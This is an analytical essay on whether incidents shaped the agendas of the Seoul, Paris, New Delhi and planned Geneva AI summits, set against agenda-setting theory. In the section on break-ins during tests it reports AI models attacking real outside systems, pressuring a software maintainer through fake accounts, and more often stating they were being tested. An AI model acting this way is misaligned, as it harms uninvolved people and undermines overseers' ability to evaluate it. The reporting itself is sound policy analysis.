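The deepfake incidents of January 2024 have the best claim to have shaped the Seoul agenda. They happened early enough, and Yoon mentioned fake news spread through deepfakes in his *Opening Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the AI Seoul Summit*. But he had warned at Bletchley, before the incidents, that fake news threatened elections, so his earlier concerns are enough to explain the remark. The companies' promise to help users recognise AI-generated sound and images also fits the incidents, but it was already one of the eight White House commitments. The clearest response to deepfakes is a British research programme worth £8.5 million, announced at the summit, which covered them among other risks, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit review* (2024). Neither the leaders nor the ministers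 mentioned deepfakes or elections in the texts they signed.

One reason may be that South Korea had already hosted a meeting that covered the subject. The Asia Business Daily's *The 3rd Democracy Summit Held in Seoul* reported that the country held the third Summit for Democracy in March 2024, with Britain among the co-hosts. Election deepfakes came up there, according to KOCIS, the South Korean government's information service. Britain had left disinformation to other forums when it planned Bletchley, and something similar may have happened with the Seoul AI summit.

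Altman's dismissal also passes the timing test. It showed how quickly a company's internal checks could fail, which matters if governments plan to rely on voluntary promises. The commitments require companies to maintain "internal accountability and governance frameworks", but that is a standard phrase, and none of the organisers connected it with OpenAI. Their silence is only weak evidence against a link, because they wanted OpenAI's signature and had good reason not to mention its troubles.

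The May events came too late to explain the agenda. The April press release shows that the plan for new commitments predates the departures, though they could still have prompted last-minute changes to the wording. The departures match the commitments surprisingly well, and a safety team collapsed just days before sixteen companies made safety promises, which could easily suggest a connection to someone who didn't know about the earlier plan. Yoon and Sunak treated the model releases as a trend, writing only that companies were releasing new models "almost every week".

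The departures came too late to change the commitments, but they did affect how people judged them. Jamie Moles of the cyber security firm ExtraHop told Computer Weekly that OpenAI's signature was "a complete contradiction" after the company had disbanded the team.

Seoul is strong evidence against the idea that a prominent event will always reach the next summit's agenda, but weaker evidence against the influence of events in general. Three of the five candidate events happened too late to be a fair test, and the hosts had planned a small follow-up meeting with little room for new subjects. None of the five involved the kind of concentrated physical harm that made the *Exxon Valdez* spill so influential. The inherited agenda was also partly a delayed effect of the warnings of 2023.

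Paris was the first summit whose agenda the collapse of OpenAI's safety team could realistically have changed, since its organisers still had almost nine months to respond. But French officials told CSIS that safety would be only one of five topics.

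## The record of Paris: DeepSeek and a change already under way

French plans for the Paris summit had stopped centring on safety almost a year before the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, three weeks before the summit. R1, an AI model that anyone could download and that competed with the best American ones, is nevertheless often said to have turned the summit from safety to competition. The Igarapé Institute's *DeepSeek's Disruption*, published on 6 February, described the organisers' "carefully crafted agenda" as "upended by an unexpected gatecrash".

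### What France had already decided

In March 2024, the French Artificial Intelligence Commission, a group of experts, gave Emmanuel Macron a plan for French AI policy. Anne Bouverot, the commission's co-chair, then became his special envoy in charge of the summit. *AI* (2024) recommended using the summit to found a World AI Organization, which would set binding standards and, as the IPCC does for climate change, assess the scientific evidence. The commission also wanted an international fund of about €500 million a year for public-interest AI, and a promise from everyone investing heavily in computing power to offer 1 per cent of it to developing countries.

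The commission then listed four other subjects on which the summit could make progress: AI for the common good, innovation in an open ecosystem, the future of work, and safe and secure systems. Together with global governance, these closely match the five tracks France adopted: public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. According to the French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs' *AI Action Summit*, groups of outside participants met regularly from the summer of 2024 to prepare the summit.

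The commission was dismissive of the British emphasis on catastrophe. Its members wrote that today's AI systems "will not lead to the end of humanity", despite the "horror scenarios" some people put forward. They supported common safety standards partly because these would create the trust that AI businesses needed.

Competition was also a French theme long before R1. The commission warned that the United States was investing 20 times as much in AI as France, and proposed a €10 billion investment fund and a drive to attract computing centres. The emphasis on industry was even older. According to France's national audit office, the government announced the second phase of its AI strategy in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT, with the central aim of spreading AI through the economy (Cour des comptes, 2025).

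The Seoul Declaration of 21 May 2024, as published by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, already contained the new title. The same day, Macron told technology leaders at the Élysée Palace that this was a moment of "strategic awakening" and that Paris would become the city of artificial intelligence (Davies, 2024, *Macron announces new investments in tech*). He also called AI a strategic priority and named nine new research and training clusters, according to the French Ministry of Culture's *France 2030*.

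Bouverot explained the new title in an interview with the Washington AI Network (2024) on 19 July. She thought the word "safety" drew attention to risks and kept people from being "on the front foot". She also said that after two summits, governments had to show they were "not just meeting to meet". She wanted to review companies' existing voluntary commitments rather than seek new ones. Her main goal was to help countries without a strong technology industry take part in AI.

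On the day of that interview, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world and grounded flights. The interviewer asked Bouverot whether such failures put more pressure on her. She replied that they increased the need for transparency, but that nobody's flight would be late because a chatbot was unavailable. AI had not caused the outage, and the summit's tracks contain no sign of it, although it was sudden, harmful and visible to everyone at once, and the organisers had nearly seven months to respond.

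About three weeks before the summit, Dennis, Clifford and colleagues described the same five tracks in *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, with safety inside the one on trust, and did not mention DeepSeek. They noted that Macron and Xi Jinping had confirmed in a joint declaration in May 2024 that China would participate, and that Bouverot's team had visited Beijing in November. DeepSeek's R1 therefore explains neither the wider agenda nor China's place at the summit. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* likewise treats the change of name, which came before R1, as the clearest sign of the move away from safety.

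### Three weeks in January and February

R1 came out on the day Donald Trump returned to the White House. Within hours, he revoked President Biden's executive order on AI. On 21 January he announced Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, SoftBank and other companies to invest $500 billion in American data centres, and on 23 January he signed a replacement order that aimed to remove barriers to American AI. All of this happened before most people had heard of R1, so DeepSeek cannot have caused it.

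Pajot (2025), in an analysis for the French think tank Ifri, called R1 the leading open model and a direct competitor to closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic. DeepSeek's claims about its low costs caused even more alarm. On 26 January, the American investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". The next day, shares in Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, fell by about 17 per cent. The company lost almost $600 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss for any American company. Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for the American industry.

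The Soviet Union had launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. Many Americans concluded that they were falling behind, and within a year Congress had created NASA and put federal money into science teaching. Comparing R1 to Sputnik therefore suggests that the country that was surprised should spend more and move faster. Nvidia's investors had drawn nearly the opposite conclusion, selling their shares because they thought AI companies might need fewer chips and less money than everyone had assumed. The comparison is also inexact because the Soviets kept their rocket designs secret, whereas DeepSeek published its model's weights for anyone to use, including its American rivals.

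R1 meets some of Birkland's criteria better than ChatGPT does. It was sudden, and it did measurable financial harm to an identifiable group, Nvidia's shareholders. However, specialists had a week to study the model before the wider public noticed it, and Pajot described the market panic as temporary. An AI summit could also do little to prevent a fall in one company's share price.

The final preparations for Paris overlapped with this excitement. On 6 February, the United Arab Emirates announced plans for a huge data centre in France. On the evening of 9 February, Macron went on television to announce €109 billion in private investment.

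### Who cited DeepSeek, and to argue what

The BBC's *World leaders set to vie for AI domination at Paris summit* described DeepSeek as "something else" alongside the official agenda and predicted that it would be a huge topic in the conference rooms. AP's *Trump's AI ambition and China's DeepSeek overshadow an AI summit in Paris* (2025) reported that the organisers invited DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. An invitation is a typical late change because the host can easily issue one without altering the programme.

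The Irish Times' *Europe tries to close the large gap as the global AI race* (2025) has the clearest example of an organiser citing DeepSeek. A French official complained that some companies wanted people to think it was "game over" for everyone else, and said that the recent news from China proved them wrong. R1 gave the French a striking new example, because a company with restricted access to American chips had apparently caught up, but the commission had made the same argument ten months earlier.

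Supporters of open models found R1 just as useful. Macron's government had been promoting Mistral, a French company that also publishes model weights, and his team wanted the summit to focus less on a race for computing power and more on sharing data. Nick Reiners, an analyst at the Eurasia Group, told AP that people saw DeepSeek as "a kind of vindication" of the view that AI did not require hundreds of billions of dollars in chips and data centres. *DeepSeek's Disruption*, the New America essay that described an upended agenda, developed the same theme by contrasting R1 with the expensive chips that Nvidia's chief executive had spent the previous year selling to governments as the basis of "sovereign AI". AP's *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025) reported that China also presented open models as a way to spread the benefits of AI worldwide.

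Nearly everyone agreed that China was now close to the United States in AI, but disagreed about what to do. The British computer scientist Wendy Hall told the BBC that DeepSeek had made people realise China was "a force to be reckoned with", and concluded that the world needed more dialogue. In a RUSI commentary, *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh cited DeepSeek's success as evidence of China's rapid progress and recommended cooperating with Chinese experts on safety. American officials drew the opposite conclusion. Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, accused DeepSeek of training R1 on stolen OpenAI data, and several governments investigated or banned its app.

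R1 is a clear example of the ambiguity that Birkland found in large events. Within three weeks, different people had used it to argue that governments should spend more on AI or could spend less, and that they should work with China or keep away from it. Hardly any of them changed their position because of R1. The technical facts were also too uncertain to settle the argument. Dario Amodei of Anthropic publicly questioned whether DeepSeek had built its model at a fraction of the American cost.

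The main speakers who called for looser rules in Paris did not mention DeepSeek, although it would have been an obvious example to cite. In *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), the president promised to simplify regulation and "synchronize with the rest of the world", and said that Europe was usually too slow. He compared France with the United States throughout. Ursula von der Leyen promised to cut red tape, and the American vice-president, JD Vance, attacked European regulation at length. Anyone who credits DeepSeek's R1 model with the deregulatory mood therefore has to rely on timing alone. R1 may still have had some influence, since heads of government rarely advertise a foreign competitor's product.

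### The investment pledges

Macron's €109 billion is easier to connect with Stargate than with DeepSeek, because he made the connection himself. Piquard's *IA : avec l'annonce de « 109 milliards d'euros d'investissements » privés*, in Le Monde, reports that Macron called the sum France's equivalent of Stargate. In his speech the next day, he said it was "at the right scale" compared with recent American announcements, given the relative size of the two countries.

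The arithmetic in Macron's comparison with Stargate is fair if he meant relative to population. The United States has about five times as many people as France, and a fifth of Stargate's $500 billion is $100 billion, slightly less than the $113 billion that €109 billion was then worth. Relative to the size of each economy, the French figure was about twice as large as Stargate's. But Macron was comparing all the recent pledges in France with a single American project, and both figures were for spending planned over future years.

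The Emirati campus made up between a quarter and almost half of the French total of €109 billion. According to DW, it would cost between €30 billion and €50 billion and use up to a gigawatt of power. Investors usually take longer to plan a project of that size than the ten days after a stock market fall. Macron also said that officials had already identified 35 sites for data centres and that France had spare nuclear electricity to supply them. Stargate probably influenced how he presented the total, and possibly how hard his staff worked to reach a large round figure, but most of the projects must have been older. The Tunisian magazine Managers also placed the pledges in a longer competition between countries that began with the release of ChatGPT.

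The European announcement followed on 11 February. Commission President von der Leyen welcomed €150 billion in pledges from investors and industry and added €50 billion, bringing the total to €200 billion (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, 2025). The total included €20 billion for "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training the most complex models (European Commission, *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment*, 2025).

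Von der Leyen did not mention R1, but her reasoning included both of its lessons. She said that the AI race was "far from over", praised open source, and wanted developers to compete on innovation and not just on chips or "financial firepower". She then announced one of the largest purchases of computing power in European history. If European leaders had taken DeepSeek's reported efficiency as their main lesson, they would have had reason to delay such spending until they knew how much computing they needed. The pledges look more like a response to American spending.

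### The foundation, the speech and the refusals

The most distinctively French outcome was Current AI, a foundation that pays for public-interest open data, software and other tools. It started with $400 million, according to techUK's *What were the outcomes of the Paris AI Action Summit?*. On the eve of the summit, AP had reported that Paris hoped to raise €2.5 billion for it, equal to five years of the €500 million annual fund that the commission proposed in March 2024. A new coalition on AI's environmental impact, with 91 partners, also had a precedent in the commission's report, which recommended making France a pioneer of AI "for the planet". The commission's most ambitious idea, a World AI Organization, was not created, which shows that a host's plans can explain what a summit discussed without guaranteeing what it would achieve.

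Vance's speech on 11 February was the sharpest break with Bletchley. He said he would not talk about AI safety and then, in the version quoted by Reuters, "I'm here to talk about AI opportunity". *Transcript of JD Vance remarks at Paris AI Summit* (Vance, 2025) records four promises: to keep American AI ahead, avoid excessive regulation, keep AI free of ideological bias, and protect American workers. Vance suspected that large companies asked for safety rules to hold back smaller competitors. Towards the end he conceded that safety concerns had not gone "out the window", but he wanted governments to concentrate on the opportunity.

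One passage of Vance's speech may well allude to DeepSeek. He warned other countries against cheap, subsidised technology from authoritarian governments, which he said would use it to get inside their information systems, and he promised to protect American AI and chips from theft. DeepSeek's free chatbot was at the centre of public attention, so many listeners would have made the connection. But his examples were CCTV cameras and 5G equipment, and American officials had been making the same complaint about China over both for years. The rest of the speech follows the policy that Trump adopted in his first week.

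The statement that the two governments refused to sign, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), lists six priorities, including wider access to AI, less market concentration, better jobs, environmental sustainability and international cooperation. Each priority had a counterpart in the French plans of 2024. Britain said the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not adequately address the harder questions of national security.

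The American reasons are less certain, but none of the explanations offered involves DeepSeek. Ó hÉigeartaigh reports a widespread belief that the administration disliked the language on diversity and inclusion. He also cites a report in the Times that the United States had insisted on leaving out existential risk, AI's environmental impact and the United Nations. The final text omits existential risk but includes the other two. Before the summit, Reiners told AP that Trump opposed the whole idea of global governance, and that France had made agreement harder by adding subjects such as work, the environment and inclusion. On this view, France's widening of the agenda, which began in 2024, helped lose the American signature once the presidency changed hands.

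### Agenda, tone and announcements

The four tests give different results for different parts of the summit.

| Part of the summit | Did R1 come before it was fixed? | Did those responsible cite DeepSeek? | Main explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title and five tracks | No | No | French planning in 2024 |
| Public-interest foundation | No, except perhaps the amount | No | The commission's proposal of March 2024 |
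| Investment pledges | Only for the final totals and presentation | No, Macron cited Stargate | Earlier industrial policy and American spending |
| Confidence that Europe could catch up | Yes | Yes, an organiser did | An older French argument with a new example |
| Vance's speech | Yes | Not by name | The new administration's policy |
| Refusals to sign | Yes | No | Objections to the text |

DeepSeek fails the timing test for the summit's agenda and passes the timing and citation tests only for its tone. The event's subject matter is also a poor match for the agenda. If the organisers had rebuilt the agenda around R1, it would probably have covered how to train models cheaply, how releasing powerful open models affected security, or whether American limits on chip exports were working. Open models did get attention, but the commission had already recommended supporting them.

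The treatment of safety is the best evidence that something changed late in the preparations. In July 2024, Bouverot still intended the summit to take stock of the companies' existing promises, and in January Dennis and colleagues still described safety as a core part of the trust track. By February, according to Ó hÉigeartaigh, organisations were presenting company safety frameworks in hotels around Paris, and the new scientific report on AI risks had been relegated to a back room. His account is first-hand, but disappointment may colour it, because he had expected the organisers to respect what Bletchley had started. He attributes the change to political realignment after the American election, which he admits he underestimated. The election came two and a half months before R1, so the organisers had far more time to adjust to it than to R1.

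## The record of New Delhi and the preparation of Geneva

### India's themes

Narendra Modi co-chaired the Paris summit, and his opening speech there in February 2025 contained most of the next summit's agenda. He said governance had to include access for everyone, particularly in developing countries, which most lacked computing power, skilled people and data. He called job losses the most feared effect of AI and recommended retraining. He mentioned deepfakes and disinformation only briefly, and offered to host the next summit in India.

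Some of these ideas dated from March 2024, when the Indian cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, a programme worth about $1.25 billion to provide computing power, assemble datasets, train people, finance start-ups and develop "safe and trusted" AI. The mission later organised the summit. After a public consultation that opened in June 2025, the organisers settled on seven working groups, which they called "chakras". These covered human capital, inclusion, safe and trusted AI, science, access to AI resources, resilience and efficiency, and economic development and social good. The safety group took its name from the 2024 programme.

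The mission's head, Abhishek Singh, gave the summit's three main goals in Transformer's *India's AI summit is trying to do too much*, published the week before the summit opened. Countries would discuss how to use AI to empower people and promote innovation, India would present itself as "the service provider for AI for the whole world", and developing countries would get better access to computing, datasets and algorithms. Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of the governance group AI Safety Connect, worried that such a broad programme would dilute what had begun at Bletchley.

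The breadth of the New Delhi programme also makes it harder to trace the influence of events. Its seven groups covered nearly every question about AI, so almost any incident would match something in it. A match in content is therefore weak evidence of influence, and dates and earlier plans matter much more.

### What the summit produced

The New Delhi Declaration, which now has 92 endorsers, does not contain the words "risk" or "safety". Its endorsers backed voluntary projects that correspond closely to the working groups. These include a charter on spreading access to AI, a shared collection of AI applications that other countries can copy, a network of scientific institutions and a guide to training workers. The safety group, which Brazil and Japan co-chaired, contributed a "trusted AI commons", a collection of tools for testing AI systems and reducing bias.

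In the Frontier AI Impact Commitments, made at New Delhi, the companies promised to share anonymised data on how people use their models and to test the models in more languages and cultural settings. These commitments would not stop the release of any model, whereas at Seoul companies had promised to hold back any model they could not make safe enough.

Singh told Transformer before the summit that the usage data could help governments decide which skills to teach, and he gave Anthropic's published data as the example to follow. He described the negotiations with companies as a "work in progress", so the data is one outcome that the host pursued and obtained.

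Companies also pledged very large investments, as they had in Paris. Reliance, an Indian conglomerate, promised $110 billion over seven years, and its rival Adani promised $100 billion by 2035. Microsoft said that its spending on wider access to AI in poorer countries was on course to reach $50 billion by 2030. Investment in Indian data centres was growing quickly before the events of early 2026. Google had announced a $15 billion project in October 2025, and Microsoft and Amazon had announced larger sums for India in December.

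### Three events in the weeks before

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress women and children in photographs, and the resulting images spread widely. On 2 January 2026, India's IT ministry gave X 72 hours to remove the material and review how Grok worked. On 10 February, the government tightened its rules for online platforms, requiring them to label AI-generated content and remove unlawful material within three hours of an official order. The rules took effect on 20 February, during the summit.

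The government published a draft of the labelling rules in October 2025, two months before the Grok episode, so the episode did not prompt them. The three-hour limit was added late, and Grok may well have contributed to it. If so, the episode influenced Indian law more than it influenced the summit. The ministry could give X orders, but a summit could only have asked the company to change its conduct.

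Deepfakes did come up in the speeches. Modi called for labels on digital content, like those on food, and said that AI should be safe for children. Emmanuel Macron also spoke about protecting children online. Both men's remarks could have been responses to the Grok episode, but Modi had publicly warned about deepfakes since 2023, and Macron was already campaigning to keep younger teenagers off social media. The episode probably led them to say more about a subject they would have raised anyway.

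**Moltbook**, a social network meant for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a person's behalf), launched in late January 2026. People could watch but were not supposed to post. Within days, screenshots of agents apparently founding a religion or complaining about their owners went viral. It was often unclear which posts the agents had produced unprompted. Security researchers soon found that the site had exposed its users' private data.

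Moltbook is the only one of the three events that an organiser is known to have cited as evidence of danger. Singh told Transformer that the organisers still recognised the risks of AI, and pointed to Moltbook, but he did so while explaining why safety was no longer the main subject. He said that "the conversations have moved on from Bletchley Park" and that in the previous two years "the worst has not come true". The network appeared less than three weeks before the summit, and neither the declaration nor the company commitments deals specifically with AI agents. In Kingdon's terms, Moltbook was a symbol to which no one had yet attached a proposal when the summit met.

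On 3 February, shares in software and data companies fell sharply in Europe and the United States after Anthropic released tools that could do some legal and other office work. The next day, the main index of Indian IT companies fell by almost 6 per cent. Investors feared that customers would need less software and fewer outside staff, which would be serious for India because it earns much of its export income from IT services.

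In the European Council data, events close to home received more attention, so this market fall should have had the best chance of influencing an Indian summit. Chatham House reported from New Delhi that the government was anxious about its technology sector because automation could displace workers in areas such as outsourced office services. The companies' promise of usage data closely fits this concern. But the human capital working group was already months old when the market fell, and Modi had spoken about job losses a year earlier. The fall may have made companies more willing to promise data on jobs and skills, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

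Two warnings about more severe risks also appeared that month. Chatham House noted that an international group of scientists had found growing real-world evidence of dangers such as AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons. The finding appeared in the second edition of the report that governments had commissioned at Bletchley, and the United States declined to support that edition. According to Transformer, Anthropic and OpenAI also said that they could no longer rule out serious risks from their newest models. Kingdon would have called these warnings indicators. They were better evidence of danger than the viral website Moltbook, which Singh chose as his example.

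### A robot dog and the four tests

On 18 February, visitors to the exhibition noticed that a robot dog on an Indian university's stand was a commercially available Chinese product. A representative had presented it as the university's own work. Officials told the university to leave, and it apologised. The next day, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic went viral for not joining hands when Modi and the other guests on stage raised theirs together.

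Negotiators had circulated the declaration's near-final text on 10 February, so neither episode could have influenced it. The summit's agenda did shape the reaction to the robot dog, because the organisers had made home-grown technology a theme of the week. Without that theme, few people outside the exhibition would have cared who built the robot.

| Event | Before the working groups were set? | Cited by the organisers? | Closest match at the summit | Explained by earlier plans? |
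|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok images | No | Only deepfakes in general | Speeches on labelling and children | Largely |
| Moltbook | No | Yes, by Singh | No specific item | No item to explain |
| Fall in software shares | No | No clear citation | Usage data; human capital group | Largely |
| Robot dog | No | Only to disown it | No specific item | No item to explain |

None of the four events passes the timing test for the agenda. They could still have affected speeches and company promises, and the evidence that Grok and the market fall did so is plausible but thin. India's own plans explain the New Delhi summit better than events do, much as French plans explain the Paris summit.

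All these events happened within two months of the summit, so they had little time to shape its agenda. The release of DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025 is a more likely influence. Its apparently low cost appealed to countries with little money for chips. But the Indian cabinet had approved public spending on computing power ten months before R1, so at most the model strengthened an existing policy.

### Whether catastrophic risk needs a smaller forum

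India's agenda also reflected what many of its guests wanted. Transformer reported that catastrophic risk is not a high priority for most developing countries, which are more worried about getting access to the technology. A government whose schools and hospitals cannot afford AI has good reason to discuss computing power first, and it has little influence over how a laboratory in California tests its models.

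Lucia Velasco of the Oxford Martin School doubts that such a large meeting could handle the most sensitive subjects, even if everyone wanted it to. She questioned why an AI superpower would discuss national security with countries far behind it, and told Transformer that it "wouldn't make sense" to tell every government about signs of rogue behaviour in one company's latest model. She favours a small core group for such matters, alongside a broader meeting. Chatham House also thought New Delhi too crowded to produce an agreement on governance. It recommended that experts and regional groups develop solutions before taking them to large summits.

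Others considered the wider guest list overdue. Rachel Adams, who runs the Global Centre on AI Governance in South Africa, said that mainstream discussions of AI safety had not included enough expertise from developing countries. At the summit, Adams and several partner organisations launched an AI safety research network for those countries. An AI-designed virus or a large cyberattack would not be confined to the countries that build the models, so a low priority today may partly reflect who has taken part in the discussion.

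If Velasco is right, a future loss-of-control incident, however alarming, might never dominate a summit of this size, because the governments concerned would discuss it elsewhere. An international governance expert still saw a reason to keep the large summits, telling Transformer that if something bad happened in 2029 and everybody agreed that they needed to meet, a meeting would already exist. Theories of agenda-setting give this argument some support, since a policy window can close while governments are still arguing about where to meet.

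### Why Switzerland wanted a summit

Switzerland's reasons for hosting are unusually well documented. UVEK and EDA's *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (2026) contains internal papers by the ministries responsible for communications and foreign affairs. In June 2025, the ministries gave the Federal Council, Switzerland's government, five aims for a summit: show off Swiss AI, build bridges between rival powers, strengthen Geneva as a diplomatic centre, connect AI with international law, and encourage Swiss companies and public bodies to use AI.

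None of the five aims refers to an AI incident. The most pressing reason concerned Geneva. The ministries warned that UN headquarters wanted to move parts of digital policy to New York, that other countries, particularly in the Gulf, were trying to attract international organisations, and that American policy was shrinking the organisations already in Geneva. They also wrote that unequal access to computing power, data and knowledge could deepen existing inequalities and concentrate power. This structural risk was part of the plan two years before the summit, although no event had prompted its inclusion.

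Money limited the plans from the start. The two ministries budgeted about 5 million Swiss francs, whereas they estimated that Bletchley had cost roughly 43 million. They said the summit could not take place unless they closed a gap of about 2 million with money from elsewhere in the federal administration, from outside it, or both. They proposed inviting ministers instead of heads of government because security for leaders would cost several million more. They also wanted to save money by holding the summit alongside the ITU's AI for Good meeting in June 2027.

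By the turn of the year, cantons, companies, foundations and universities had promised 2.5 million francs, more than enough to close the gap. India had yet to agree formally. According to the ministries, hosts were chosen through an informal arrangement between the previous, current and next host. The Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026) confirmed on 28 January that Switzerland was ready to host. Swissinfo (2026) reported that President Guy Parmelin made the announcement in New Delhi on 19 February.

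On 12 August 2026, the Swiss Federal Council set the theme of innovation and trust and appointed Fabiola Gianotti as its delegate for the summit. Gianotti is an Italian physicist who ran the particle physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025. She will coordinate the preparations, help to set the practical focus and recruit senior participants. The estimated cost of the summit had risen to about 6 million francs. Sponsors will provide part of the funding, but the government promised that they would have no influence over the agenda.

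On 15 September, Albert Rösti, the minister in charge, stated the purpose more directly. According to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026), he described the main aim as showing that Switzerland offers the best basis for investing in AI. Companies and researchers, he said, would mostly cover innovation, while the state would focus on trust, including regulatory questions that no country could answer alone. The French and Indian summits had a similar division, combining diplomacy with a trade show.

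### Break-ins during tests

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

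The UK AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) reported a separate case from July. During one of its own tests, a Claude model attacked a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) found that no harm had resulted. When researchers replayed the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how much their behaviour had really improved.

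These incidents are closer to the fears behind the Bletchley summit than anything that happened before the earlier summits. The models did something in the real world that their developers had not intended, and it affected people who had not agreed to take part. The British institute grew out of the preparations for Bletchley, so an outcome of the first summit has produced a possible focusing event for the fifth.

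The incidents still only partly meet Birkland's criteria. They were sudden and revealed possible harm, but they did not threaten a specific place or community. The companies and testers knew about them before the public did and could prepare an explanation. Several similar disclosures within a few months may also have made each one less surprising.

The cause is also ambiguous. The published accounts lend support to blaming either the models' behaviour, which might lead governments to demand proof that a model is under control before its release, or the faulty set-up, which better-isolated test systems might be enough to fix. Advocates of either remedy can therefore cite the same incidents. Because testing revealed the problem before anyone suffered serious harm, companies could even present the disclosures as a success, as the nuclear industry did after Three Mile Island.

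### Signs of the incidents in the preparations

The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, immediately before AI for Good, according to Digital Watch's *AI for Good Global Summit 2026 puts Geneva at centre* (2026). Anthropic made its first disclosure more than three weeks later, so participants could not discuss it. The dialogue is therefore a useful record of Swiss priorities before the incidents became known.

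Rösti spoke there for about forty countries in the Freedom Online Coalition, which promotes human rights online. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reports that he named three threats: arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and the weakening of institutions. For 2027, Switzerland wanted to emphasise participation by all countries and closer links between rules, science and practical uses. Two days later, Rösti called for international regulation within as lean a framework as possible, according to *Schweiz setzt auf minimale internationale KI-Regulierung* (2026). Loss of control was not among the threats or priorities in these reports.

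The August outline appeared thirteen days after the first disclosure. The Swiss government kept to the aims it had been developing for a year, and the Federal Council did not mention the incidents in its announcement. Its priorities included "safe use", but that phrase would have been ordinary in any year, so it does not show that the incidents influenced the agenda.

Political pressure grew in the autumn. In September, 22 heads of state and government called for stricter international oversight of the most capable AI systems (Reich, 2026, *Drei-Punkte-Plan formuliert*). On 2 October, Schurter reported that members of every group in the National Council, the larger chamber of the Swiss parliament, wanted global AI risks at the centre of the Geneva summit (2026, *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung*). Thirty parliamentarians also founded a group on AI (Inside IT, 2026, *Parlamentarische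 Gruppe KI formiert sich*).

The Social Democrat Linda de Ventura and 14 fellow parliamentarians want Switzerland to use the summit to start work on a binding treaty to control severe risks from the most capable AI. Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026) reported on 13 November that the Federal Council opposed their motion, although it partly shared the concern. The Federal Council supports a separate cross-party motion that asks for a more ambitious summit and the money to pay for it.

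Gerhard Andrey, a Green politician and one of that motion's sponsors, says the government hesitated at first but has since become more ambitious. Andrey (2026), in *Parldigi direkt*, calls for independent testing of AI models and for international rules on extreme risks, similar to the rules for nuclear energy and large banks. He suggests that an existing Swiss cybersecurity institute could do the testing and that several countries could share an AI laboratory modelled on CERN. In Kingdon's terms, he is a policy entrepreneur with proposals ready.

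Andrey does not mention the testing incidents, although they would have been an obvious example for an article about independent testing. He bases his argument on the speed of AI progress and on companies largely testing their own models. The incidents may have made his colleagues more receptive, but so could the general growth in AI's abilities. The order of events is consistent with the incidents having affected Swiss politics, but there is no citation to support this.

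Two other events, both from the first half of 2026, have had a clearer influence. American export controls restricted foreigners' access to leading models, and AI bills used up some companies' annual budgets within months. An official preparatory conference on 10 November took these shocks as its starting point. The organisers wrote in *AI Sovereignty* (2026), from the C4DT centre at the technical university EPFL in Lausanne, that the shocks had made Switzerland's dependence on foreign AI "concrete and urgent". The events therefore passed the citation test, but sovereignty was already one of the government's interests in June 2025, so they probably made an existing theme more prominent.

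### What to expect in June 2027

Geneva will be a better test of whether events shape agendas than any summit since Bletchley. Anthropic's first disclosure came almost eleven months before the opening, and the organisers have deliberately left the framework open to new developments. The testing incidents happened early enough to affect the programme, unlike Moltbook before New Delhi or the departures from OpenAI before Seoul.

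Under the theory, the theme and the two priorities should stay the same, since nearly any event can fit within them. If the incidents have an effect, it should appear in the programme, probably as a session or joint project on testing AI agents. The proposals for independent testing are ready and would suit Switzerland's wish to be known as trustworthy. A binding treaty is less likely, because the government opposes starting the process and American support would be hard to get.

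The European Council study also suggests that access to foreign models will get more attention than the break-ins. The break-ins involved an American company and British testers, whereas export controls directly affect Swiss companies and universities. Attention to the break-ins will probably fade before June unless something worse happens or campaigners keep raising them.

Two results would count against these expectations. If the organisers gave loss of control a major part of the programme, and drafts or official papers cited the incidents as the reason, events would matter more than the records of Seoul, Paris and New Delhi suggest. The evidence would be stronger still if Switzerland dropped its opposition to a treaty process because of the incidents, and not simply because of a vote in parliament, which can instruct the government to act.

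The opposite result would be a programme with nothing substantial on testing or controlling AI agents. The incidents had plenty of time to influence the agenda, politicians had proposals ready, and the host had promised to stay flexible. If the incidents still had no effect, it would be hard to argue that an incident without serious harm can change a summit's agenda when the host has other plans.

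## Comparing the summit texts: events against hosts and geopolitics

The word "risk" appears 18 times in the Bletchley Declaration, four times in the Seoul Declaration, once in the Paris statement and not at all in the New Delhi Declaration. Most of this decline had happened by the Seoul summit in May 2024, before DeepSeek released R1 or Joe Biden left office, so neither event can have started it.

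### What the words show

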